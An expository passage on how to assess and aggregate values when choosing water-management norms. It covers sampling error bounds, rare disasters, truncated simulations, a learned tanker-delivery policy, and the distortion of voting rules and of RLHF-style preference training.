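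Sierra and colleagues do the same for alignment, computing their usual average over a random sample of paths, each cut off after a set number of steps. In their prisoner's dilemma, they used 20,000 paths of 10 steps. In all but one of their 17 test cases, one player had a fixed move and the other chose between two, so there were only 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible paths from a given starting point. Going through them all would have been exact and quicker than sampling. Sampling is more useful for a reservoir with many users, which has far more possible paths.

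### How far off the sample can be

The score of a path is an average of numbers between −1 and 1, so it lies in that range too. Let $\bar X$ be the mean score of $x$ independently drawn paths, and $\mu$ the mean over all paths of that length. For scores between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\bar X - \mu| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2xt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

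Here $b - a = 2$. If the assessor accepts a probability $\alpha$ of being off by $t$ or more, setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{2}{t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

The assessor needs 800 × ln 40, or about 2,950, paths to estimate the true mean to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the corresponding formula for quantities between 0 and 1, which requires 738 runs because the range is half as wide.

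The total number of possible paths doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 2,950 sampled paths are enough for a month or a decade, as long as the assessor can simulate each one to its end. Halving the error takes four times as many sampled paths. Ten steps on one path don't count as ten independent observations, because they share the same weather and the same earlier decisions.

By this formula, the 20,000 paths of Sierra and colleagues guarantee a margin of 0.02. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) used 500 paths of ten steps, which guarantee a margin of only 0.12, and Montes and Sierra did the same in 2022. The real error may be much smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that jump between −1 and 1, while the average wealth gap among 200 agents probably varies little from run to run. But the assessor has to show this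 before claiming a smaller margin.

Searching for the best norm makes sampling errors worse. Suppose 100 tax codes all have a true alignment of 0.6, and the estimates typically miss by 0.02. The highest estimate will be around 0.65, and the program will pick that code only because its sample was lucky. Montes and Sierra's genetic algorithm keeps 100 codes and runs for up to 500 rounds, so it may compare 50,000 estimates. They write that carrying over the best codes guarantees that the top alignment never falls between rounds, but when scores are sampled, this holds only for the estimated alignment.

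A larger sample helps. Keeping all 50,000 estimates within 0.05 of their true values at once, with 95% confidence, takes about 11,600 paths for each code, only roughly four times as many as a single code would need. A simpler precaution is to score the winning code again on new paths and report the second score.

Software for this kind of analysis can also overstate the certainty of its results. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reviewed existing tools and found that many use unsound statistics and produce wrong results more often than their stated error rates. Estimating the margin of error from the spread within the sample can make it too small. If 500 simulated droughts all score 0.6, the spread is zero and so is the estimated margin, even if some unsampled drought would score −1.

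Budde and colleagues also stress that guarantees about averages require a known limit on the score of a path. Alignment scores are bounded by definition, but the cost of a drought in euros may not be. For bounded scores, they recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers the whole distribution of scores, not just the mean. With 2,950 paths, it limits the error in the estimated share of paths below any score to 2.5 percentage points, for all scores at once. The district could then report both the average equity and how often equity falls below 0.7.

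### Rare disasters

Suppose that under one pumping norm, a village's tank runs dry on one path in a thousand. The probability that 500 random paths include no such path is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61.$$

The assessor will more likely than not report that the village was never without water. Even after examining 2,950 paths, the assessor would still have a 5% chance of missing the disaster. If the disaster appears in none of 500 paths, the assessor can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 0.6%.

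This can happen even when the estimate of the average is excellent. If ordinary paths score 0.5 and the disaster scores −1, the disaster lowers the mean by 0.0015, far less than the margin of 0.05. A designer who uses the average has already decided to give such an event very little weight, and so loses little when the sample leaves it out.

The same gap in the sample makes an estimated minimum unreliable. An estimated average can be too high or too low, but an estimated minimum can only be right or too optimistic, because the worst path in a sample is never worse than the worst path overall. No fixed number of samples guarantees a correct estimate, since a disaster might happen on only one path in a million.

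One remedy is *importance sampling*, in which the program makes the disaster more likely in the simulation and then corrects the estimate to compensate. If it raises the frequency from one in a thousand to one in ten, 500 paths will contain about 50 disasters. The program then counts each as a hundredth of a disaster, which brings the estimate back to about 0.001. In this example, the typical error is a tenth of that from ordinary sampling.

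*Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016), a paper on the systems that keep trains off conflicting routes, describes *importance splitting* for the same purpose. In the district, a program could simulate droughts until some leave the reservoir half empty, then make many copies of those and continue simulating from that point. It could do the same when the reservoir is a quarter full. If a tenth of the runs pass each of three such stages, the overall probability is one in a thousand, though no stage is rarer than one in ten.

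Both techniques require someone to say in advance what the disaster is and roughly how it comes about. The district can direct its simulations towards empty tanks, but the 0.61 still applies to failures nobody has thought of.

### Cutting the paths short

Sierra and colleagues limit the length of paths because some systems run indefinitely. This causes a different kind of error, since the assessment misses any effects that come after the limit. Suppose a norm lets farmers pump groundwater freely. Pumping raises the district's welfare by 0.1 in each of the first ten months, but then the wells turn salty and welfare falls by 0.5 in each of the next ten. The average monthly change is +0.1 over ten-month paths and (1 − 5)/20 = −0.2 over twenty-month paths.

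Sampling more ten-month paths only makes the assessor more confident in the wrong answer. The estimate approaches +0.1, and its confidence interval covers only the first ten months.

If computing time is fixed, the assessor can draw fewer paths when each path is longer. With time for 29,500 simulated months, the assessor can run 2,950 paths of ten months, with a margin of error of 0.05, or 1,475 paths of twenty months, with a margin of 0.07. Only the second estimate, though less precise, shows that the norm is harmful. It therefore makes sense to work out how long the consequences take to appear before deciding how many paths to draw.

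The designer can limit the cut-off error by giving later steps less weight. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, everything after step 29 together has less than 5% of the weight, so leaving it out changes the score by less than 0.05. But the error shrinks because distant harm barely counts. If the designer gives the distant future more weight, as Sierra and colleagues allow, an early cut-off causes an even larger error.

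Another possibility is to have the program check during each run whether it can stop. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) does this for systems that move between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. Such a system eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, such as those in which the wells are salty. The method checks for signs that this has happened and ends the run once it is very likely. It also extends to long-run averages. Besides the simulator, it requires only the smallest probability of any possible step, but this is rarely known for a real aquifer.

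### A truck that looks one step ahead

The tanker simulation by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows how short foresight can affect a value. Equity again depends on the Gini index of water per person. Each truck move takes about an hour, during which the four villages use water at different rates. The more water they have, the faster they use it. In the main run, the 25-person village starts with no water and the truck distributes three million litres, or 50 full loads. Even with only three ways to divide each load, there would be more than 10<sup>23</sup> schedules.

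The simplest policy, which always picks the move with the highest equity an hour later, scored an average of 0.71 over the run, and equity got worse over time. The truck never visited the smallest village. It also delivered too much to the village of 260 people, possibly because many roads pass through it.

The consumption rates in the paper show that this neglect arises because the policy considers only the first hour after a delivery. The smallest delivery in the simulation is 15,000 litres, which is 600 litres each for the small village's 25 people. At the starting levels, and with no other deliveries, equity after one hour is 0.928 if the village gets nothing and 0.925 if it gets that delivery. By this measure, leaving 25 people without water is slightly more equitable than giving them too much. But the village quickly uses up the surplus, and after three hours equity is 0.899 with the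 delivery and 0.893 without it.

Looking only one step ahead can be enough. *On admissible behaviours for goal-oriented decision-making of value-aware agents* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2023) used values to rule out courses of action in an earlier water-distribution problem. According to the 2024 paper, the paths that were best at every step in that problem were also best overall, provided the equity measure always rose when water went from someone with more to someone with less. The Gini index also has this property, so short foresight leads to worse results in the tanker simulation because of the villages' consumption and the limits on the truck's movements, not because of the measure.

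To look further ahead, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program kept a table of estimates of how good each action would be in the long run and corrected it after every move. It trained on 30,000 runs with random starting levels. It maximised average equity, so later hours counted as much as earlier ones.

The researchers also had to simplify the problem for the learner, so they sorted the water in each village into a few bands, which left at most about 60,000 states. With their settings, most bands are 115 litres wide, so the learner's table doesn't distinguish a village with 20 litres per person from one with 110, even though the legal minimum is 100. The program still calculated equity from the exact amounts.

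They trained two main policies. The first, which we call the tolerant policy, follows the ε-local rule with a tolerance of 0.1 at each step. The second has the same tolerance but also incurs a penalty during training whenever equity falls below 0.7.

| Policy in the main run | Average equity | Fell below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 0.71 | many times |
| Tolerant | 0.842 | once |
| Tolerant with a floor of 0.7 | 0.812 | never |

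Accepting small losses for an hour raised average equity considerably. Adding the floor lowered the average by 0.03 but kept equity above 0.7 throughout. The tolerant policy's one lapse came at about step 40, so an assessor who cut paths off after ten steps, as Montes and Sierra did, would have missed it. With a cut-off of one step, the worst of the three policies would have ranked first, because by definition no other policy has higher equity after the first move.

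A path with violations can outscore a path without them if its average equity is high enough, although the researchers state that their penalty prevents this. The penalty therefore doesn't set a floor, and residents who were promised one would be right to object. The formula multiplies the share of steps in violation by a factor and subtracts the result from the path's average equity. The factor can't exceed average equity divided by the average share of violations. If those averages are 0.82 and 5.6%, the factor is at most 14.6. A path with average equity of 0.86 and one violation in 200 steps then scores about 0.79, which beats a path with no violations and average equity of 0.75.

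### A thousand starting points

A single run is weak evidence, so the researchers also tested the policies from 1,000 random starting states. They added a learner that could choose any move during training and had to stay within the tolerance only during the test. Then they tightened the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 without retraining.

| Policy | Tolerance 0.1: equity | Steps below 0.7 | Tolerance 0.01: equity | Steps below 0.7 |
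|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained in training | 0.86 | 3.65% | below 0.81 | at least 18% |
| Tolerant | about 0.82 | about 5.6% | below 0.81 | at least 18% |
| Tolerant with a floor | about 0.82 | about 5.6% | 0.84 | 3.56% |

Before the change, the unconstrained learner was best on both measures, even though it had never trained with the tolerance or the floor. The researchers suggest this was because it had explored more of the possible states. So if ethical constraints keep a learner from finding out what works during training, they can make its conduct worse by the standard they express.

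After the change, the unconstrained learner and the tolerant policy did much worse, probably because their plans relied on later moves that the tighter rule forbade, such as a detour to a small village. The policy trained with a floor did better than before, which the researchers take as evidence that the floor worked as intended. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show why a policy would improve when it has fewer moves to choose from, and the policies might have ranked differently after another training run.

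The 1,000 starting points do not settle this because they all test the same trained policies, and the paper gives one result for each policy with no spread between training runs. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of 0.04 with 1,000 samples, as large as the gap between 0.86 and 0.82, though the actual margin is probably smaller. The rise in violations to 18% is large enough to take seriously either way.

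The simulation is also very simple, with one road map, one truck and four villages with known rates of consumption. Nothing breaks down, the weather doesn't change, and nobody complains or hoards water. The experiment shows that foresight can matter this much to equity, but how much it would matter in a real district depends on how slowly the effects of a delivery appear there. The learned policies also had to check at every move which actions were within the tolerance, and the researchers expect this to become infeasible when the truck can unload any amount of water.

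### When a cruder measure ranks better

A designer may have good reasons to judge schedules by their worst moment. Suppose schedule X always leaves every village with at least 50 litres per person. Schedule Y always leaves at least 60, except on one path in a thousand, where a tank runs dry. The true minimum is 50 for X and 0 for Y, so X is better by this measure. But an assessor who samples 500 paths at random has a 0.61 probability of missing every path where the tank runs dry, and would then find a minimum of 60 for Y and recommend it.

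Now suppose the assessor instead counts how often any village has less than two days' supply in its tank. This measure reflects people's values less accurately, because nobody cares about stored water for its own sake and a village with one day's supply may be fine. But if a tank falls that low on 5% of paths under Y and never under X, 500 paths under Y will almost always include some where it does, and the assessor will rank X first.

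The cruder measure works better here because it counts low reserves, which are common and come before the tank runs dry. If a burst pipe empties the tank, the amount of water stored beforehand may not predict it at all. An assessor can check how often low reserves come first by using the targeted simulations described earlier to produce many dry tanks, then looking at the days before each one. If low reserves precede nearly all of them, counting low reserves is a sensible measure for everyday use.

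The designer faces a similar choice about how many years to score. A score for twenty years of river health is closer to what the conservation group wants than a score for one year. But if the forecast after the third year is mostly guesswork, the long score may rank one norm above another only because of quirks in the model. Measuring fish stocks and groundwater at the end of the first year might work better, since both give some indication of the river's health in later years. The designer should publish both the measure the group wants and the one the software uses, so that the group can object when they diverge.

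### Settling for good enough

An assessor can avoid some of this work by satisficing, which means stopping once a result is good enough. Montes and Sierra's search for a tax code was set to stop at 0.9. It reached 0.95 for equality and 0.93 for fairness. The paper calls these results optimal, but a search that stops at 0.9 can miss better ones. For the two values combined, the search reached only 0.66, so it must have stopped because it ran out of rounds.

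Satisficing also reduces the work needed to assess each option. Legay and Delahaye describe using statistical tests to decide whether a system meets a specification, which can take far fewer runs than estimating precisely how well it meets it. Suppose the district wants to reject norms with an alignment of 0.5 or less and accept those with 0.8 or more. The assessor can pass every norm whose sample mean is above 0.65. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 270 paths keep the risk of either mistake below 5%, compared with 2,950 for an estimate to within 0.05. Norms between 0.5 and 0.8 may pass or fail, and the district has to accept either result.

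When the standard is a minimum, a program can stop simulating a path at the first violation, as the railway checker does. A bad schedule may fail within days, and only good schedules need to be simulated to the end.

A program that stops at the first estimate above a threshold will tend to stop at one that is too high by chance, so the threshold should include a margin for error. If the district requires 0.9 and the margin is 0.05, the estimate should be at least 0.95.

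Some thresholds require more foresight than others. To check that a move is within 0.1 of the best available, the truck has to compare only the states it could reach in the next hour. To stay above a floor at all times, it has to avoid moves that look fine now but leave no acceptable move later. If the truck empties its tank at a dead-end village when equity is 0.71, equity is still above the floor but may fall below it before the truck can refill and come back. To allow for this, the district could set the daily standard above the real minimum, say at 120 litres per person instead of 100. The extra 20 litres would cover about five hours of the smallest village's consumption when water is scarce.

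## What does aggregation lose when information or computing time is short?

Even if the assessor scores every schedule correctly, the designer still has to combine people's views. Often he knows only how each person ranks the options, and sometimes he cannot compute his rule's choice before the reservoir gates have to open. He can ask people more questions to make up for missing information, but if he lacks computing time, he needs a simpler rule or an approximation.

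### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose 100 residents choose between schedules A and B. Fifty-one of them value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, so they hardly care which is chosen. The other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A majority vote picks A, which gives a total welfare of 51 × 0.51 = 26.01. B would have given 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 73.99, about 2.8 times as much.

Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed a measure of such losses in 2006. The *distortion* of a rule $f$ is the worst-case ratio between the welfare of the best option and the welfare of the option the rule picks:

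$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{v}\frac{\max_{j} \mathrm{SW}(j \mid v)}{\mathrm{SW}(f(\succ_v) \mid v)}$$

Here $v$ lists everyone's values, $\mathrm{SW}(j \mid v)$ is the sum of the values for option $j$, and $\succ_v$ is the set of rankings that the values produce. The rule uses only these rankings. Researchers usually assume that each person's values add up to 1, so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers.

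The majority vote was a reasonable choice, because the rankings would have been the same if the 51 had cared intensely and the 49 hardly at all, and picking B would then have lost a factor of 3. When opinion is evenly split, either choice can turn out three times worse than the other. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a similar example.

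The losses can grow with the number of options, $m$. Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins, so among $n$ people the winner is the favourite of at least $n/m$. Each of them values their favourite at no less than the average, $1/m$, so the winner's welfare is at least $n/m^2$. No option can have a welfare above $n$, so the distortion is at most $m^2$, which is 9 for three schedules and 100 for ten. No rule that picks a single option from rankings alone can make the worst-case distortion grow more slowly than $m^2$.

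There is no limit to how many times more valuable the best option can be than the Borda count's winner. Suppose three groups rank four schedules, from best to worst, as A, X, B, C; B, X, C, A; and C, X, A, B. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place, X gets 6 points and the others get 4 each, so X wins. But if each group values only its first choice, X has no value to any group, while each of the other schedules has value to one.

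Choosing plurality over Borda for this reason would be rash, because X might also be nearly as good as everyone's favourite, which would make it an excellent compromise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) criticises the classical measure for favouring plurality, a rule that social choice theorists widely disregard.

A randomized rule can reduce the growth to the order of $\sqrt{m}$ as the number of options $m$ increases. This growth rate reveals little about a choice among three schedules, so *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) examines how to compute a rule's exact worst case, and how to find the best rule, when there are few options.

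### If disagreement is like distance

The bounds are much lower if people and options have positions in a common space and the aim is to keep the total distance from people to the chosen option low. Political opinions on a line from left to right are the usual example. Suppose a new standpipe can go at site A or site B, which are 1 km apart. Half the residents live at B, and the other half live midway between the sites. If those in the middle slightly prefer A, the vote is tied. The average walk would be 0.75 km to A and 0.25 km to B.

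That ratio of 3 is also the best that any rule can guarantee without drawing lots, however many options there are. A simple rule called Plurality Veto achieves it. Each option starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from their least favorite option that still has points, and the option that loses the final point wins. In the drought table, schedule A starts with two points (from the farmers and the households) and C with one, so A wins whatever the order of turns.

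Random draws help here too. A *maximal lottery* is a random draw with the odds set so that no other option or draw would be preferred to it more than half the time. In *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, Ye (2026) gives equal weight to a maximal lottery and a lottery based on vetoes, and proves that the combination has a distortion of 2.5. The previous best was 2.753, and no rule can get below about 2.11.

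These guarantees depend on treating preferences as distances. Gölz and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, if one person likes both X and Y and another likes X, the second person must also like Y fairly well. But the farmers may like both night irrigation and a bigger pumping quota, while the conservation group likes night irrigation and hates the quota. A designer who expects people to support the same option for different reasons should not rely on the figure of 3.

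### A few questions about intensity

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, add a few questions to the rankings. The simplest version asks each person how much their favourite option is worth to them, adds up the answers for each option and picks the option with the highest total. In the vote between A and B, 51 people value A at 0.51 each, for a total of 26.01, and 49 people value B at 1 each, for a total of 49, so B wins.

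If each person gives a value for their top $\lambda$ of $m$ options, the distortion is at most $1 + (m-1)/\lambda$. With ten options, asking each person for one value lowers the bound from plurality's 100 to 10, and asking for three lowers it to 4.

A more sophisticated method searches down each person's ranking for the last option worth at least, say, half as much as the favourite. It then treats every option ranked above that one as having the same value. Repeating the search with other fractions keeps distortion below a fixed limit and takes on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions for $m$ options. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 questions instead of 1,000 for a thousand options. For eight options, it is about nine, so the designer might as well ask about all eight.

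People find such questions harder than ranking, so researchers wanted to avoid them. But the guarantees still hold, with somewhat larger constants, if people's answers are off by a limited factor. Amanatidis and colleagues also show that yes-or-no questions, such as whether B is at least twice as good as A, are enough.

Rough answers are therefore less of a problem than answers that cannot be compared between people. The guarantees for numerical answers do not require each person's values to add up to 1, so the designer has to choose a common scale first. The method also does not protect against a farmer who deliberately exaggerates.

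### Language models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models face the same problem on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program fits one score to each answer, and the developer trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. The usual fitting method treats all the comparisons as if one person had made them, with some random error. When people want different things, the scores aggregate their preferences, whether or not the developer intended it.

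Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which rule this amounts to. Let $r(y)$ be the score of answer $y$, and $\sigma$ the noisy-choice formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. If each answer can have any score, the best fit satisfies

$$\text{average win rate of } y = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big],$$

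where $z$ is a randomly drawn rival. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the scores rank the answers by their average win rates, and that is the Borda ranking. The equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2023.

Training therefore has the same weaknesses as Borda. Suppose three of five people prefer answer A to answer B, so A scores higher. The developer then adds B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against B′, for an average of 70%. B now scores higher than A, even though nobody's preference between them has changed.

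Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility such methods can lose. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and picks the better of two answers with a reliability of $\beta$, the same for everybody. They let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so the losses do not come from small samples. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

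$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. If a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

Suppose, for example, that 18.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With a $\beta$ of 4.6, people split almost exactly evenly on every pair of answers, because the minority's strong preference makes their choices much more reliable than those of the majority, who hardly care. The special answer is worth 0.187 on average and the others 0.081, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others.

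Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a maximal lottery over answers instead of fitting scores, and it matches the best possible guarantee. RLHF does worse, and so does *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular shortcut that is equivalent to RLHF in this model. The table gives the distortion for large $\beta$.

| Method | Any answer allowed | Model must stay close to its original behaviour |
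|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison each | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| NLHF | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

Developers usually keep the model close to its original behaviour, so the last column matters most. Suppose 96% of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 4% value only B, at 1. With a $\beta$ of 4.6, B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.4%. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, RLHF scores B above A, although A is worth almost five times as much on average. This does no harm if the trained model can answer C. But if the original model almost never answered C and training must keep the model close to the original, RLHF will push it towards B rather than A.

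The example relies on people comparing answers that the model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the original model, which would be a more favourable case. For some ways of pairing the answers, they find no upper limit on RLHF's distortion.

### Mistakes that carry information

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable. People make more mistakes when little is at stake for them, so occasional mistakes help show how strongly they care. In the vote between A and B, with a $\beta$ of 4.6, the 51 residents who hardly care would choose A only 52% of the time, while the other 49 would choose B 99% of the time. B would then win about 73% of all comparisons. If nobody made mistakes, A would win 51% of the comparisons.

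This works only if everyone is equally careful. The model uses the same $\beta$ for everyone, so it doesn't account for people like the nurse who answers between shifts, and 2.34 may be too optimistic for a real population.

A designer who wants a rule other than the sum needs more than one comparison per person. An even split over an option may mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half love it and half hate it. A rule that protects the worst-off must distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences, under mild assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

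Developers can also use what they know about their users to give different answers to different groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst case, but the test covered only coffee preferences. The drought district can't use this method for its reservoir, because everyone gets the same release.

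### Rules that are hard to compute

With three schedules, the district can apply almost any voting rule by hand. Some attractive rules become very slow when there are many options:

- The Kemeny rule minimises pairwise disagreements with people's rankings.
- The Dodgson rule, named after the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours in people's rankings to beat every other option by a majority.
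- Maximum Nash welfare picks the allocation with the highest product of utilities. This is hard when the goods are indivisible, like pumps or tanker trucks.

All three problems are *NP-hard*. A method that solved every case of one of them in time bounded by a fixed power of the case's size could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that the problems for the Kemeny and Dodgson rules are NP-hard.

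NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case, so small cases can still be easy. Three schedules have six possible rankings and ten have about 3.6 million, which a laptop can check quickly. Twenty have 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but a program doesn't have to check them all. The number of disagreements caused by putting a schedule last depends on which schedules come before it, not on their order. The program can therefore build the best ranking from the best rankings of smaller sets, and twenty schedules form only about a million sets.

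The difficulty of computing the Kemeny rule depends mainly on the number of options. Having few voters helps little, since the problem is NP-hard even with four. When a large electorate chooses among three schedules, the result is easy to compute under both voting rules, because the program only has to count how many people submitted each of the six possible rankings.

The difficulty of maximizing Nash welfare also depends on what the district is dividing. Suppose two farms both value five pumps at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The product of the farms' totals is highest when the 30 points of value are split as evenly as possible. Handing out the pumps from most to least valuable, each to the farm with less so far, gives totals of 17 and 13 and a product of 221. The best split gives one farm 8 + 7 and the other 6 + 5 + 4, for a product of 225. The district could find it by checking all 32 possible allocations,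 but with forty pumps there would be about a trillion to check. Water can be divided as finely as the district likes, and if each farm's benefit is proportional to the water it gets, standard methods find the highest product quickly.

### What an approximation can break

An approximation may come very close to the best score and still lose the property that made the rule attractive. When each person's value for a share is the sum of their values for the items in it, maximizing Nash welfare (the product of people's values for their own shares) guarantees that nobody would prefer another person's share once a suitable item was removed from it. Suppose two farms share 20 identical pumps. Giving each farm ten yields a product of 100, while giving one eleven and the other nine yields 99, only 1% less. But the farm with nine would still prefer the other farm's share after one pump was removed from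 it, so the guarantee fails.

Fitting scores to comparisons can violate an even more basic requirement, that an answer everyone prefers to another should score higher. RLHF meets this requirement if every answer can have any score, because it then follows the Borda ranking. But real systems compute scores from features of the answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted scores can reverse a unanimous preference. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, so the best overall fit may put a unanimous pair in the wrong order if that improves the fit on comparisons that count more in the total.

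Checking such a property is usually much easier than finding the best option. The farms can compare their shares in a minute, even if nobody can prove that the allocation has the highest product. So a designer who uses an approximation should test its result for the properties he promised, rather than rely on how close its score is to the best possible score.

### Voting over policies

So far the options have come in a list, but a system that acts over time has to choose a policy, and there are far too many policies to list. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider several people who agree on how the world works but have different reward functions.

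If we add up the reward functions and find the best policy for the total, changing one person's scale can change the result, as with the conservation group's tripled scores. This is a problem because rewards inferred from behaviour have no fixed scale.

People could vote on policies instead, since a ranking stays the same when the scale changes. Alamdari and colleagues' test problem has 243 states and six actions, so there are about 10<sup>189</sup> policies that pick one action in each state. To avoid ranking them one by one, Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy as a point, based on how often it leads to each combination of state and action. These points form a solid shape in many dimensions. A person's rank for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume taken up by policies that person likes less.

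Suppose the district only has to decide what share of the water goes to irrigation, from 0 to 100%. Farmers always want more and the conservation group always wants less. The farmers prefer a 70% share to 70% of the possible policies, and the conservation group prefers it to 30% of them, whatever units each group uses for its rewards.

The *max-quantile* rule maximizes the lowest of these percentages, so it picks a share of 50%. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that beats about 37% (1/*e*) of the alternatives for every person, no matter how many people there are. The Borda rule adds up the percentages. Here they add up to 100 for every share, so it scores an even split the same as giving the farmers everything.

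The rules also differ in how hard they are to compute:

- A program can approximate the max-quantile policy efficiently, with a random sampling method to estimate volumes.
- It can do the same for the *proportional veto core*, under which any 30% of the people can block roughly the 30% of policies they like least.
- Plurality, which picks the policy that is optimal for the most people, is NP-hard, and even good approximations are out of reach in general.
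- Approval voting is easy if people approve every policy that beats up to 37% of the others, and NP-hard if they insist on more than 87.5%.
- The difficulty of the Borda rule is an open question, though the researchers suspect that it is NP-hard.

Plurality is the easiest rule to compute for a short list of options but among the hardest for policies. General-purpose optimisation software still solved the hard rules in the researchers' experiments. The max-quantile policy is also guaranteed a share of the highest possible Borda score. For example, if it beats 50% of policies by every stakeholder's values, its score is at least half the maximum.

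In the experiments, an inspector could visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents. The researchers gave people rewards on randomly chosen scales, then measured inequality after putting everyone's returns on the same scale. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the Gini index of their returns was 0.44 for the sum of rewards, 0.29 for the egalitarian rule, and about 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile. These results show the harm that arbitrary scales can do, but not that voting beats an egalitarian rule applied to rescaled rewards.

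Volumes have the same weakness as rescaled scores, since both depend on which options are possible. If the pumps can deliver at most 80% of the water to the farms, the max-quantile share is 40%. If new pumps raise that limit to 100%, the share rises to 50%, so the farmers gain from capacity that nobody proposes to use. The rule also ignores how strong preferences are, so a village's need for drinking water counts no more than a farmer's mild preference unless the district excludes policies that leave the village short of water.

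### Simple rules and ideal ones

Choosing a rule requires weighing its theoretical merits against what people must do to use it. The last column of this table is a judgment, not a research finding.

| Rule | What people supply | Computing | Explaining it to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a favourite | trivial for a list | very easy |
| Plurality Veto | a ranking | trivial | easy, and a meeting can carry it out |
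| Sum of scores | scores on a common scale | trivial for a list | easy, if people accept the scale |
| Maximal lottery | pairwise choices | fast | hard, and the result is random |
| Kemeny | a ranking | slow with many options | the aim is easy, but checking the result is hard |
| Highest product | scores with a meaningful zero | slow for indivisible goods | moderately hard |
| Max-quantile | a reward function | fast, with estimated volumes | the aim is easy, but the volumes are hard |

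More computing can't replace missing information. In the vote between A and B, plurality, Borda, Kemeny, Dodgson and the maximal lottery all pick A, because they all follow the majority when there are only two options. Plurality picks B if voters are also asked one question about how much they care. A district choosing among three schedules should therefore put its effort into asking people how much they care, and can use a simple voting rule.

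If people won't answer such questions, two rounds of simple ones may still help. In *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026), voters learn how many people favour each option, then mark those they approve of. If disagreement behaves like distance, the distortion stays below a fixed limit however many options there are.

Sophisticated rules are more useful when the district has to divide forty pumps or choose a policy for a whole season. Residents can't check the calculation, but they can check its result if the district tells each village how much water it would get in a dry month and which other policies that village would have preferred.

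## How can bounded agents reach agreement, and when should they approximate it?

The rules for combining values take people's views as given. But people can also talk, and what they learn from each other may bring their views closer before anyone applies those rules. Theorists have worked out that when there are many people and many issues, reaching agreement can take far more talking than anyone has time for. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to estimate what people would agree to instead of waiting until they do.

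### Two people who keep talking

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same beliefs, called a *common prior*, cannot "agree to disagree". They may learn different things and form different probabilities for an event. But if these probabilities become *common knowledge*, so that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, the probabilities must be equal.

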